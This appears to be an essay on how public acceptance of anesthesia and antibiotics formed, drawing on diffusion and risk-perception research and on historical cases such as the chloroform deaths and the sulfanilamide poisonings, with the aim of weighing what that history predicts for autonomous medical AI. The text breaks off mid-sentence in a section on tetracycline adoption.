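# How public acceptance of new medical technologies formed, and what that predicts for AI

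## What acceptance means and how it can be studied

Public acceptance of a medical technology is people's willingness to use it, to let doctors use it on them, or to tolerate its use by others. Anesthesia, antibiotics, vaccines, organ transplants and genetic testing are ordinary parts of medicine today, but they became ordinary at very different speeds. Some met organized resistance, and some later lost users.

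Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the question of acceptance in a new form. Most medical AI advises a doctor, who then makes the decision, but a few systems decide by themselves, such as the one that renews prescriptions in a pilot in Utah. Will people accept systems that decide without a doctor as they came to accept penicillin or ether, the first widely used surgical anesthetic? Medicine is a reasonable place to look for an answer because doctors, patients and governments have left more than two centuries of records of their arguments over new and risky treatments. The comparison is limited, however, because all five technologies examined here were eventually accepted.

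### Four senses of acceptance

Acceptance can mean four things. A stated attitude is what a person tells a pollster or a friend about a technology. Personal use is whether that person takes the drug or has the operation. Researchers measure it across a population as uptake, the share of eligible people who use a technology. Tolerance of use by others is people's willingness to let neighbors, schools or hospitals use a technology, whatever they would choose for themselves. Political permission is a decision by a legislature, regulator or court to allow, pay for or require a technology.

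These often occur separately. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers (2003) describes a two-year campaign to persuade housewives in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, to boil their drinking water. A health worker visited every home several times, and visited 21 families between 15 and 25 times each. Eleven families began boiling their water. Villagers classed foods and drinks as "hot" or "cold" regardless of their temperature. Boiled water counted as "hot", and they believed only the sick should drink it. One woman, whom Rogers calls Mrs. A, boiled a potful every morning because she had a sinus infection and custom required it, though she did not understand the health worker's explanation of germs.

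The government in this case not only permitted boiling but campaigned for it. The villagers tolerated it in the sick but disapproved of it in the healthy. The campaign's uptake was about 5 percent. Mrs. A would count as a user in any tally, though she had never accepted the idea behind the campaign. A person could be similarly divided over AI. She might tell a pollster that she distrusts it, use it to renew a prescription because the clinic is closed, not mind if her neighbor does the same, and vote for a candidate who wants to ban it for children.

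Acceptance can also change over time. Rogers divides a person's decision into five stages: learning that the innovation exists, forming an attitude, deciding whether to adopt it, using it, and seeking confirmation that the choice was right. At the last stage, people can reverse their decision, which Rogers calls discontinuance. They may do so because they are disappointed or because something better has arrived. A fall in uptake is therefore ambiguous until we know what people switched to.

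### Four influences, and what makes an AI system autonomous

Four influences on acceptance recur across the medical cases. A visible failure is a widely known harm or deception linked to a technology. It can change public opinion even if the technology turns out not to have caused the harm. Regulation means the rules on who may sell or use a technology, and on what evidence. Its strictest common form in medicine is premarket approval, under which nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence for it. Professional endorsement is public or personal support from the occupation trusted to judge the technology, as when a doctor recommends a vaccine or takes it herself. Recourse is a harmed or dissatisfied person's ability to refuse, appeal, complain, sue or claim compensation. Some countries offer no-fault compensation, which pays for harm without proof that anyone was negligent.

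The influences are hard to tell apart because they tend to occur together. A scandal may frighten patients, prompt doctors to withdraw their support and lead a regulator to suspend sales, all in the same month. If uptake then falls, researchers cannot tell from the timing alone which of these caused it.

An autonomous AI decision-maker is an AI system whose decisions take effect without a person approving them first. Software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan for a radiologist to review is advisory, while software that reads the scan and sends the patient a referral, or tells her she does not need one, is autonomous. An autonomous system can still have human oversight, meaning that a person can review, correct or stop its decisions, because much of this can happen after the decisions take effect.

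This difference changes how two of the influences work. With an advisory tool, the doctor endorses each decision by acting on it, and a patient who is harmed knows whom to complain about. With an autonomous system, the profession has to endorse the whole system in advance, and someone has to decide who answers for its mistakes.

### Rogers on why some innovations spread faster

Rogers explains differences in the speed of adoption mainly by how potential users perceive five attributes of an innovation. Relative advantage is how much better people think it is than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits their values, past experience and needs. Boiled water failed on this attribute in Los Molinas. Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. One villager who rejected boiling asked how microbes could survive in water that would drown a person. Trialability is how far people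 can experiment with it on a small scale. In a study of Iowa farmers, everyone who adopted hybrid seed corn had first planted it on part of his land. Observability is how easily users and the people around them can see that it works. Rogers notes that solar water heaters in California often appeared in clusters of three or four on one block.

He gives the most weight to relative advantage and compatibility. The website Legal Evolution quotes him as reporting that the five attributes together explain between 49 and 87 percent of the variance in rates of adoption. That range is very high for social science and should be treated with some caution. People tend to think well of things they already use, so if researchers ask about the attributes after adoption, part of the correlation may come from adoption's effect on people's opinions.

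Medical technologies differ a great deal in observability. A patient who wakes from surgery having felt nothing knows that the ether worked, but the parent of a vaccinated child who never catches measles sees nothing happen. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) argued that preventive measures spread slowly partly because people must act now to avoid something unwanted later, so the reward is delayed and hard to see. An AI system that makes fewer errors than doctors do would have the same difficulty, because no single patient could see its advantage, which would appear only in statistics about many patients.

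Even an advantage that everyone can see may not be enough to get an innovation adopted quickly. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave the sailors on one of his four ships three teaspoons of lemon juice a day. They stayed healthy, while on the other three ships 110 of 278 men had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The naval physician James Lind confirmed the value of citrus in 1747 by comparing it with five other remedies. The British Navy adopted citrus in 1795, and the merchant marine followed in 1865. Rogers attributes the delay to rival remedies with their own supporters, to Captain Cook's reports, which did not support citrus, and to Lind's low standing in naval medicine. In the terms used above, citrus lacked professional endorsement. The sailors also had little say, because the adopter was the Admiralty, much as a hospital or an insurer might be for AI.

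### Slovic on risk and trust

Rogers's attributes deal mostly with what draws people to an innovation, while the psychologist Paul Slovic studied what frightens them. His method, summarized in *Perception of risk* (1987), was to have people rate many hazards on many characteristics and then look for characteristics whose ratings rose and fell together. Two factors accounted for most of the variation. The "dread" factor combines a feeling of having no control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The "unknown" factor combines novelty, harm that is unobservable or delayed, and risks that science does not yet understand. Nuclear power, for example, scored high on both factors.

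People may weigh these features against perceived benefits. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed, gives vaccines as an example. Vaccines are man-made, any harm falls on children, and state laws impose the risk. All of this raises fear, but for some people the danger of the disease outweighs that fear. An autonomous AI system would plausibly score high on the unknown factor because it is new and hard to inspect. Its score on dread would probably vary by task, with renewing a blood pressure prescription scoring lower than deciding who gets a liver transplant.

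Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust in the people who manage risks is much easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues gave participants 45 statements about how a nuclear power plant was managed and asked how each would change their trust. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalyzed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good news raised it by an average of 3.07. The statement that raised trust most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant, which is a form of recourse, and the one that lowered it most was that records had been falsified.

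Slovic's explanation was that bad events tend to be definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good performance is diffuse. A day on which a power plant runs safely hardly counts as an event. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones.

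The main challenge came from Eiser and White, who suspected that the choice of industry had produced part of the result. Many people already disliked nuclear power, so bad news about it also confirmed what they believed. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005), they described six good and six bad events to participants and said these had happened in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news affected trust more than good news did for the nuclear industry, but good news had the larger effect for drug makers, whom participants viewed less negatively. They also found that a good policy raised trust more than a single good event did. The two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also suggested that people's initial trust matters, as well as the kind of news.

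There is also some evidence from a real disaster. Eiser surveyed people living about 16 kilometers from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown modestly, and a person's attitude before the accident still predicted their attitude after it well.

How managers behave after an error also seems to matter. In another experiment, Eiser and White varied whether plant managers had judged a danger correctly and whether they had been open about it. Trust rose more when managers openly admitted a false alarm than when they caught and reported a real danger. It fell steeply only when managers missed a danger and concealed it. In a related study, participants lost trust in a doctor who wrongly judged a situation to be safe and, to a smaller extent, in doctors in general.

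That last result suggests that one system's failure could damage the reputation of all medical AI, but there is contrary evidence. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* summarizes 21 studies that Annabelle Roberts and two colleagues ran with nearly 12,000 people. After one bad exchange with a person, participants' distrust of the next person rose about twice as much as trust rose after a good exchange. When the partner was an algorithm, trust did not fall, even if the algorithm kept all the money in a cash game. Roberts thinks people do not see dealings with AI as social and so do not generalize from one AI agent to another. Losing money in a game is very different from receiving a wrong prescription, and I would not be surprised if an injured patient reacted differently.

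It is less clear whether people react more strongly to failures they live through than to failures they read about. In *Vulnerability or resilience?*, Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023) had 286 Chinese students play a trust game. They found an asymmetry when the students learned from experience but not from a description. That asymmetry was only borderline significant (p = 0.050), and Slovic had found an asymmetry using written descriptions.

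On balance, the asymmetry looks real, but it is strongest where people already dislike an industry and where someone has hidden the failure. Public opinion of medical AI before its first notorious error may therefore matter about as much as the error. In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, Bearth and Siegrist object more broadly to treating public trust as a deficit that needs repair. They have a point, since high acceptance is not in itself a success, and people who refuse a technology that later proves dangerous have judged well.

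### What each kind of evidence can show

A case history, such as that of scurvy, gives the order of events and the reasons people offered at the time. It is the only source for most of what happened before opinion polls. But many things changed at once, so we cannot test whether the cure for scurvy would have been accepted sooner if Lind had been more famous.

Natural experiments partly solve this problem. In a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not cause affects some people more than others, and comparing the groups gives an estimate of its effect. The estimate is valid only if the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Eiser's Chernobyl survey was not a natural experiment, because everyone he questioned had heard about the accident, so he had no unaffected group for comparison.

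Randomized trials assign people to groups by chance and give the strongest evidence about causes. They suit small interventions, like a letter from a doctor or a change in the wording of an offer. Researchers could not ethically create a scandal to study its effects, and few governments would let chance decide where a licensing law applies.

A survey with a well-drawn sample measures stated attitudes across a population and can track them over the years. It is a poor guide to what people will do, particularly with a technology they have never encountered. Vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly vary the details of a short imaginary case, can isolate the effect of one detail, such as whether a doctor reviews the AI system's decision. But they still measure only what people say about an imagined situation. White and Eiser's comparison of nuclear power with drug makers has this limit.

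Deployment records show what people did when the technology was available, and what complaints and injuries followed, but they give little evidence of why people acted as they did. People who sign up for a pilot are seldom typical, the company running it often controls the data, and a clinic that offers an AI system but no doctor will record high uptake whatever its patients think of the system.

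## The historical record: anesthesia

Surgical anesthesia is the standard example of a medical innovation that people accepted almost at once. On October 16, 1846, the Boston dentist William Morton had a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital inhale a vapor while the surgeon John Warren removed a tumor near the patient's jaw. The man muttered during the operation and later compared the pain to having his skin scratched with a hoe. The next day a woman inhaled the vapor before having a fatty tumor removed from her arm and reported feeling nothing. The surgeon Henry Bigelow announced the discovery to other doctors on November 18 in *Insensibility during Surgical Operations Produced by Inhalation* (1846). He included bad cases, such as a young man whose pulse sank so far that he could not lift his head until his attendants had made him walk for half an hour.

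Morton had applied for a patent and would not say what the vapor was. *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary* (Jacobson, 1896) reports that the hospital's surgeons refused to continue until he told them it was ether. They then used it when they amputated a young woman's leg on November 7. Bigelow was confident enough to let his daughter take ether for a tooth extraction.

The news crossed the Atlantic by letter and journal. Robert Liston operated with ether in London a few days before Christmas, as Fitzharris (2017) recounts, and surgeons in Paris began around the same time. In November 1847 the Edinburgh physician James Young Simpson introduced chloroform, which was easier to inhale and worked faster. John Snow, London's first specialist anesthetist, gave it to Queen Victoria in 1853 and 1857, according to the Wood Library-Museum of Anesthesiology's *Famous Patients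 in Anesthesia*.

### How fast adoption was

In *Slow Ideas* (2013), the surgeon Atul Gawande writes that doctors in most regions of the world had used anesthesia by June 1847, and that virtually every hospital in America and Britain had adopted it within seven years. The early dates fit his account well in the capitals of Europe, but less well in the United States, where the discovery was made. The first operations under ether that Jacobson could find were on February 13, 1847, in New York and on July 19 in Philadelphia, nine months after the Boston demonstration. Earlier operations may have gone unrecorded, but Philadelphia's doctors had a reason to wait. In December 1846 the editor of the city's *Medical Examiner* called ether a scheme to tax the public's pockets and asked how a Philadelphia jury would view a death under ether. Jacobson blames the delay on the profession's hostility to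 patented remedies.

The historian Stephanie Snow found in *Operations Without Pain* (2006) that many British doctors gave up ether after their first trials because it often excited patients instead of making them insensible. She thinks anesthesia might have stayed marginal in Britain without chloroform.

Hospitals that adopted anesthesia did not always give it to most of their patients. Surgeons at the London Hospital performed 124 amputations between 1852 and 1857 and used chloroform in only 28 percent of them. Whether a patient received anesthesia also depended heavily on the surgeon. In a sample of 26 operations at St Bartholomew's Hospital in 1850, one surgeon used it in two-thirds of his cases, another used it in about a third, and another never used it.

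The use of anesthesia also depended on who the patient was. The historian Martin Pernick studied American hospital records for his book *A Calculus of Suffering*. As Coulehan (1998) summarizes, surgeons thought that women, white people and the wealthy felt more pain than men, Black people, Native Americans and the poor, and they chose whom to anesthetize partly on that basis. Surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital adopted anesthesia quickly. *Surgical operations at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1846 and 1847* (Andrew, Gitlin and Desai, 2022) reports that the number of operations rose soon after the demonstration and that women's share of surgical patients doubled, but surgeons still performed some operations without anesthesia. In London, William Fergusson of King's College Hospital gave ether to 44 percent of his female surgical patients and 33 percent of the men between February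 and August 1847.

These beliefs were inconsistent. Bourke's *Pain Sensitivity* (2014) shows that doctors described the same outsiders as both too primitive to feel much pain and too weak to bear it. Her examples suggest that people often used the supposed physiology to justify judgments they had already made about rank. The habit lasted at least until 1901, when an obstetrician wrote that at a birth the doctor acts as an anesthetist "among the higher classes".

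### Deaths under chloroform

The first widely reported death came less than three months after chloroform's introduction. Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old from the Newcastle area, had safely had a toenail removed under ether in October 1847. On January 28, 1848, a surgeon held a cloth with about a teaspoonful of chloroform to her nose so that his assistant could remove another. She died within about three minutes. The 1859 editorial *Anæsthesia and Anæsthetics* reprints the evidence. The inquest jury found that chloroform had killed her and that nobody was to blame. Simpson insisted that she had choked on the brandy and water given to revive her.

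More deaths made his defense harder to sustain. A list reprinted in July 1852 under the title *Anesthesia* includes 23 deaths, from Cincinnati to Hyderabad. At least ten of these patients had come for treatment of a toenail, a tooth or a finger. Many had seemed healthy, and some died after inhaling for only a minute, so neither doctors nor patients could tell in advance who was at risk.

Seven people then died under chloroform in London between March 1853 and December 1854, six of them in leading teaching hospitals. The deaths greatly reduced its use. At the London Hospital, the share of amputations performed under chloroform fell from 60 percent in 1852 to 14 percent in 1853 and 9 percent in 1854. These percentages are based on small numbers (22 amputations in 1854), but use at King's College Hospital also fell in 1854.

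Stephanie Snow concludes that surgeons, not frightened patients, caused the drop in chloroform use, and John Snow's casebooks support this. In 1854 the number of hospital patients he anesthetized fell by 17 percent, while the number of private patients fell by only 6 percent and his private dental cases rose by 24 percent. Hospital surgeons decided whether their patients had chloroform, whereas private patients had more say. The two groups had different operations, so the comparison is imperfect, but both lived in the same city and could read the same newspapers. By 1856 use had recovered at King's College and in John Snow's practice.

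War experience helped restore confidence. The British army's principal medical officer in the Crimea had warned against using chloroform after severe gunshot wounds because he believed the pain of the knife was a useful stimulant. His surgeons widely ignored him. Mayo Clinic (2024) reports more than 25,000 French cases without a death and 20,000 British cases with one. These figures probably understate the risk of chloroform, since an army surgeon could easily attribute a death on the table to the wound.

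Doctors in the American northeast had meanwhile gone back to ether. In 1861 a journal editor reported a death at the Northampton Infirmary in *Still Another Death from Chloroform* and asked whether doctors should keep using chloroform at all. He called its ordinary use unjustifiable while ether was available, and predicted that if doctors did not stop, patients would choose pain over any anesthetic.

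People kept accepting anesthesia even though publicly reported deaths from it continued for decades. In January 1898, *Deaths from Anæsthetics* used British inquest reports to continue its count of the past year's deaths. Earlier installments had reported 49, and this one added 13, with more to follow. The compiler considered the total a minimum. The count does not include the number of operations, so it cannot show whether anesthesia had become more or less dangerous since the 1850s.

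### Why use continued

Patients wanted anesthesia, and they could judge the result for themselves. The first people to try ether at King's College Hospital had earlier refused operations because of the pain. A dock worker with a crushed leg refused amputation at the London Hospital until staff told him he would feel nothing. Fergusson operated on about one in eight of his surgical patients before ether and about one in three afterwards.

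Surgeons also benefited, because a motionless patient gave them time. When William Lawrence removed a diseased eye under ether, he recalled an earlier patient who had writhed in agony, and he estimated that ether had saved him 20 minutes. Simpson calculated that deaths after major amputations in British hospitals had fallen from 29 to 23 in every 100 cases, but according to Stephanie Snow, few doctors would trust such figures over what they had seen themselves. They had some reason for caution about the figures, since surgeons had chosen which patients received ether.

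It also mattered that doctors had a substitute, because those who feared chloroform could still operate painlessly with ether. Jacobson reports that Massachusetts General Hospital gave ether more than 1,000 times in its first three and a half years of using it, without a death. The 1859 editorial was wrong to call ether absolutely without danger, and two of the 13 deaths listed in January 1898 involved it. But most doctors who compared the two thought ether was much safer.

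London kept chloroform, the more dangerous drug, because British surgeons had struggled with ether and found chloroform easier to use. Boston's surgeons had a reliable way of giving ether, and Stephanie Snow adds that they feared being sued if a patient died under a high-risk drug. Legal recourse may therefore have influenced which anesthetic doctors chose without reducing acceptance of anesthesia itself. The evidence is only suggestive, because surgeons in the two cities also differed in skill and habit.

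### Childbirth and the story of religious opposition

Popular histories often include the story that clergymen condemned pain relief in childbirth because of God's words to Eve, "in sorrow thou shalt bring forth children". Gawande repeats the part about the clergy. The story of religious resistance goes back at least to an 1879 note, *Religion and Chloroform*, which reports a London lecturer saying that some people had objected on scriptural grounds, and that Simpson had replied that God put Adam into a deep sleep before removing his rib.

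Farr (1980), in *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia*, examined the arguments made at the time and called the religious opposition a myth created by historians. Opponents mostly wanted to keep pain because they thought it necessary for survival or useful in diagnosis, though some had moral objections. Farr found that the opposition lasted less than 15 years.

Charles Meigs, a Philadelphia professor and the most influential American opponent, fits this description fairly well. He called labor pain a "desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of life-force" and argued that a woman's answer when asked if the forceps hurt was a better guide than any rule of anatomy. Reilly (1861), in *The Miracle of Anæsthesia*, noted that Meigs had earlier described the same pain as agony. Reilly estimated that Meigs had taught more than 6,000 students that chloroform in labor was dangerous and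 violated morals and religion. This is an adversary's summary, but it suggests that religion played some part in the argument.

Other doctors only wanted proof of Simpson's claim that chloroform made childbirth safer, and his first paper had described only six patients, according to *John Snow's Practice of Obstetric Anesthesia*.

One piece of evidence favors the older story. The casebook of Edinburgh's maternity hospital shows a marked rise in anesthesia over the 11 months after Simpson published a pamphlet answering religious objections in December 1847. But chloroform had arrived only about six weeks before the pamphlet, which could explain the rise equally well. Farr's case is stronger on organized opposition. Private scruples would have left few traces in print, so nobody can say how many women or midwives had them.

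### A patient who refused

Adults in London hospitals could refuse operations, and some did. Surgeons generally accepted their decision. A case in Hooksett, New Hampshire, shows how little protection a younger patient might have. *Death While under the Influence of Chloroform*, published in August 1852, describes a girl of about 15 with a tumor on her thigh. She had agreed to its removal after strong urging, but on the day of the operation she ran away and hid. People found her and brought her back by force. She begged them not to make her inhale anything, saying she would bear the pain but knew the vapor would kill her. The doctor insisted. Others held her down while her uncle, who had no medical training, gave her chloric ether, a solution of chloroform in alcohol. She died within minutes of the operation starting.

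Because the tumor posed no immediate danger, the medical journal that reported the case criticized the doctor for overruling the patient and for letting an untrained man give the drug. But it blamed her death on fright and regretted that the case discredited a useful drug. The doctor planned to say nothing until people forgot. One case cannot show how common such force was, but it does mean that a count of people anesthetized includes some who never accepted anesthesia.

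### The comparison with antisepsis

Infection killed as many as half of the patients who had major operations in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1867, Joseph Lister published his method of preventing it with carbolic acid, and death rates in his own practice fell sharply. But two decades later, surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital, where ether had become famous, still washed their hands carelessly and operated in coats stiff with old blood. Gawande estimates that Lister's recommendations took a generation to become routine.

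He points to two differences between anesthesia and antisepsis. Pain was visible and immediate, while germs were invisible and did their damage days later. This is close to what Rogers called observability. Anesthesia also made surgeons' work easier, whereas carbolic acid burned their hands. He rules out some obvious explanations because both innovations could attract paying patients, contradicted what surgeons believed, and were technically awkward.

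Anesthesia had both advantages and antisepsis had neither, so it is hard to tell from these two cases which advantage mattered more. Childbirth offers a partial test. A woman in labor felt the benefit of chloroform at once, but her doctor gained less from it than a surgeon did and, if Meigs was right about forceps, lost a source of information. Resistance to anesthesia lasted longer and was more respectable in childbirth than in surgery, which suggests that a technology's convenience for the person applying it independently affects its acceptance.

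The choice between ether and chloroform also tests Gawande's explanation. Both gave the same visible benefit, and ether's main advantage was a lower risk of a rare death that most surgeons would seldom see. His explanation would predict London's preference for chloroform, but it would predict Boston's return to ether only if one adds the fear of lawsuits, which could make a rare death matter to a surgeon who had never seen one. It also leaves out the retreat of 1853 and 1854, when a few conspicuous deaths outweighed a benefit that every surgeon could see.

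Another objection to treating slow adoption as a failure is that doctors who wait for better evidence may often be right. *The spread of medical innovations*, a Cognition and Culture commentary on Gawande's essay, cites a review of ten years of articles in a leading medical journal, many of which suggested that a current practice did not work. Lister's critics were wrong, but the same caution about chloroform would have served patients well.

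### Safety reform more than a century later

Systematic work on the safety of anesthesia accelerated only in the late 1970s and the 1980s, by which time almost nobody questioned its use. In 1978 the engineer Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues in Boston published a study based on interviews with anesthesiologists about their mistakes and near misses. They collected 359 preventable incidents and attributed 82 percent to human error, such as using the wrong syringe or failing to notice a disconnected breathing tube.

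Malpractice claims gave patients a form of recourse and became a second source of information. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on closed cases. About a third of the first 1,541 claims involved breathing problems, and reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented most of those injuries.

Harvard's nine teaching hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985 that required an anesthetist to stay in the room and to check breathing and circulation continually. The national society followed in 1986. John Eichhorn later counted the serious accidents caused solely by anesthesia among relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. He found ten in 757,000 cases before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, the later cases would have included about three accidents, so chance could explain the difference.

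## The historical record: antibiotics

Antibiotics met very little resistance, less than anesthesia had. The lasting problem has been that people are too willing to use them. Two early disasters with antibacterial drugs each killed scores of people, but neither turned the public against such drugs for long.

### The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings

The first of these disasters involved a sulfa drug. Sulfa drugs came into use in the 1930s, a few years before penicillin. They are synthetic, so they were not antibiotics in the original sense of substances made by microbes. People had high hopes for them. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the *New York Times* reported in 1936 that a sulfa drug had cured President Roosevelt's son of a severe throat infection.

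The following June, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, and sent 633 shipments around the country. The solvent caused kidney failure. Patients stopped passing urine and suffered severe pain, vomiting and convulsions for one to three weeks. Many were children with sore throats. The usual count is 105 deaths, though USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* gives 107.

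Selling an untested poison was legal in 1937. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to act. FDA inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, with help from many doctors and obstruction from a few. One doctor in South Carolina said that none of his five patients had died, when four had. The company's owner denied any responsibility.

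A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years. The FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* credits the public outcry with pushing it through and reshaping its rules on drugs. Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938. Manufacturers now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, and some proposals for premarket approval of AI are modeled on this requirement. It was weaker than full premarket approval because an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Congress began requiring explicit approval in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe.

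The poisonings changed the law much more than they changed demand. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* cites an estimate that Americans bought $150 million worth of sulfa drugs and $250 million worth of antibiotics in 1950. Sales may still have dipped in the winter of 1937. The poisonings probably did no lasting damage to demand because people could blame the solvent and the company, since patients had already taken sulfanilamide safely as a tablet.

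### Penicillin, from rationing to prescription

Alexander Fleming isolated penicillin in 1928, but its value as a medicine became clear only in 1940. It was comparatively nontoxic and cured some infections that sulfa drugs could not, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (2017). Enthusiasm for it was reasonable, because just before its introduction about 80 percent of patients with blood infections from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* died.

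During the Second World War, the US government gave almost the whole supply of penicillin to the armed forces and researchers. Officials tried to limit publicity to avoid raising false hopes, but newspapers ran stories of dying children and last-minute deliveries, and some printed instructions for making penicillin in the kitchen. The University of Pennsylvania's *Penicillin and the American Public* quotes a Baltimore woman who wrote to Roosevelt in 1943 that she had given the country two sons and wanted the drug for her husband.

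The government allowed limited sales of penicillin through hospitals in May 1944 and ordinary commercial sales in March 1945. As the drug was about to reach drugstores, Time magazine reported that only a few cities and states, including New York City, Pennsylvania and Florida, required a prescription. The 1938 law did not define prescription drugs, so the FDA decided case by case. Congress adopted a national definition in 1951 that covered drugs unsafe to take without a doctor's supervision. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Humphrey-Durham Amendment of 1951*, a minority in the House of Representatives objected that the bill threatened "the traditional right of self-medication".

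Britain never had a comparable period of open sale. In August 1944 it was still reserving official supplies for the forces, air raid casualties and clinical trials. Chemists' shops began selling penicillin on June 1, 1946, but only on prescription. By early 1947 penicillin was plentiful, and Sir John Mellor, a member of Parliament, asked why buying it without a prescription was still a crime. In the debate, recorded in Hansard (1947), he argued that penicillin was harmless. He said frequent use might make a person's body respond less to it, but people should be free to follow medical opinion or ignore it. Another member recalled curing a sore throat in America with two pieces of penicillin chewing gum.

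The government replied that Fleming and other experts had warned of resistant bacteria, which would endanger other people as well as the patient. The real disagreement was about this risk to others. Mellor would have had a fair case for leaving the choice to the patient if overuse harmed no one else, but resistant bacteria spread. The Otago Daily Times (1947) reported that supporters of the bill that replaced the wartime order made the same argument, saying that a man who took small doses might infect his wife and children with penicillin-resistant germs.

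Antibiotic resistance was already a danger in 1947, when the bacteriologist Mary Barber reported a 30 percent rate of penicillin resistance in staphylococci from 100 patients at Hammersmith Hospital in London. But in Norway, the director of health, Karl Evang, faced harsh public criticism in the late 1940s for limiting certain antibiotics, according to *Less Is More*.

Prescription rules moved the decision to use a drug from the patient to the doctor. The rules could reduce overuse only if doctors were more cautious than their patients, and the next drug gave reason to doubt that they were.

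### Chloramphenicol

Parke-Davis introduced the antibiotic chloramphenicol in 1949 under the name Chloromycetin. It worked against an unusually wide range of bacteria and was the best treatment for typhoid fever. By 1952 about 8 million patients had taken it, and some had developed aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Time's *Drugs Are Dangerous Too* reported that the FDA had linked the drug to at least 72 deaths.

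The FDA kept the drug on the market for serious diseases but required a warning on the label. In July 1952 Parke-Davis wrote to 200,000 physicians about the danger and advised against using the drug for minor infections. Use fell, though there is little evidence of how far. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Naissance d'un blockbuster* describes a two-year "relative eclipse".

Sales then recovered completely, peaking in 1961 at between $68 million and $80 million. Publishers Weekly's *Adverse Reactions* estimates that about 40 million Americans took the drug during the 1950s, far more than could have had typhoid or the other diseases for which specialists thought it necessary.

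Two lawsuits show how this happened. In *Love v. Wolf*, Carney Love's doctor, John Wolf, had prescribed her chloramphenicol in 1958 for a sore gum and then for bronchitis. She took up to 96 capsules, had no blood tests and developed aplastic anemia. By one estimate, the company had by then put its warnings before doctors between 85 and 90 million times. But it had also told its sales representatives that the FDA had cleared the drug with no restrictions on the diseases it could treat. Wolf knew about the risk, but he testified that the representatives had brought papers in 1958 suggesting that the drug was "not as bad as it had appeared in 1952", and that his colleagues' use of it also influenced him. This account comes from the California appeals judge Pierce, who had to present the evidence in the light most favorable to Love. He added that the company's officers seemed sincerely to believe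 in their drug.

In 1961 the FDA ordered the first boxed warning, for the label of chloramphenicol. Many doctors would not have seen it, because it went to the pharmacist with the drug. Phyllis Stevens, a mother of three with a chronic lung condition, received chloramphenicol six times in 1964 and died the following year. A jury awarded her family $400,000. The state's supreme court upheld the verdict in *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co*, where Sullivan (1973) wrote that heavy promotion could cancel out a warning. The courts therefore offered recourse, but too late to affect prescribing in the drug's best-selling years.

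The rarity of the harm also helped chloramphenicol. FDA's *Drug Therapeutics & Regulation in the U.S* puts the risk of fatal anemia at up to about 1 in 20,000 patients. A doctor who gave the drug to 200 patients a year could expect one such death in a century, but would see infections clear up every week. Surgeons in the 1850s were in a similar position with chloroform, but they cut back sharply after a few deaths in their own city's hospitals. Most chloramphenicol deaths, by contrast, happened weeks or months after treatment and were scattered across the country, so a doctor could reasonably doubt that the drug was to blame. Chloramphenicol eventually became a drug of last resort.

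### Colleagues or advertising?

Wolf cited both salesmen and colleagues as reasons for his prescribing. The most famous study of how doctors adopt a drug tried to measure the influence of colleagues. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, sociologists at Columbia University, published it in full as *Medical Innovation* (1966). They studied tetracycline, an antibiotic introduced in late 1953, and Pfizer paid for the research.

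The analysis followed 125 general practitioners, internists and pediatricians in four Illinois cities. Interviewers asked each doctor to name the colleagues he turned to for advice, those with whom he discussed cases, and those he saw most often as friends. To avoid relying on doctors' memories, the researchers searched local pharmacies' prescription files covering three days in roughly every month after tetracycline's release. They dated a doctor's adoption of the drug from the first prescription of his they found for it. Because they skipped most days, some of these dates must be too late, especially for doctors who seldom prescribed the drug.

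Doctors whom many colleagues named adopted the drug sooner than isolated ones. Among these well-connected doctors, adoption sped up over time, as it would if each new user persuaded others, while isolated doctors adopted at a steadier rate. In the first months, doctors who were linked to each other also tended to start at about the same time. The researchers inferred that the drug had spread partly by personal influence, which mattered most while it was new and doctors were unsure of it.

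Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien challenged this in *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001). Manufacturers had advertised tetracycline heavily, and the earlier analyses had left this out. Both the number of colleagues using the drug and doctors' exposure to advertising changed over the same months, so a model without advertising could credit colleagues with its effect. Van den Bulte and Lilien collected data on advertising in medical journals and estimated a model of this general form:

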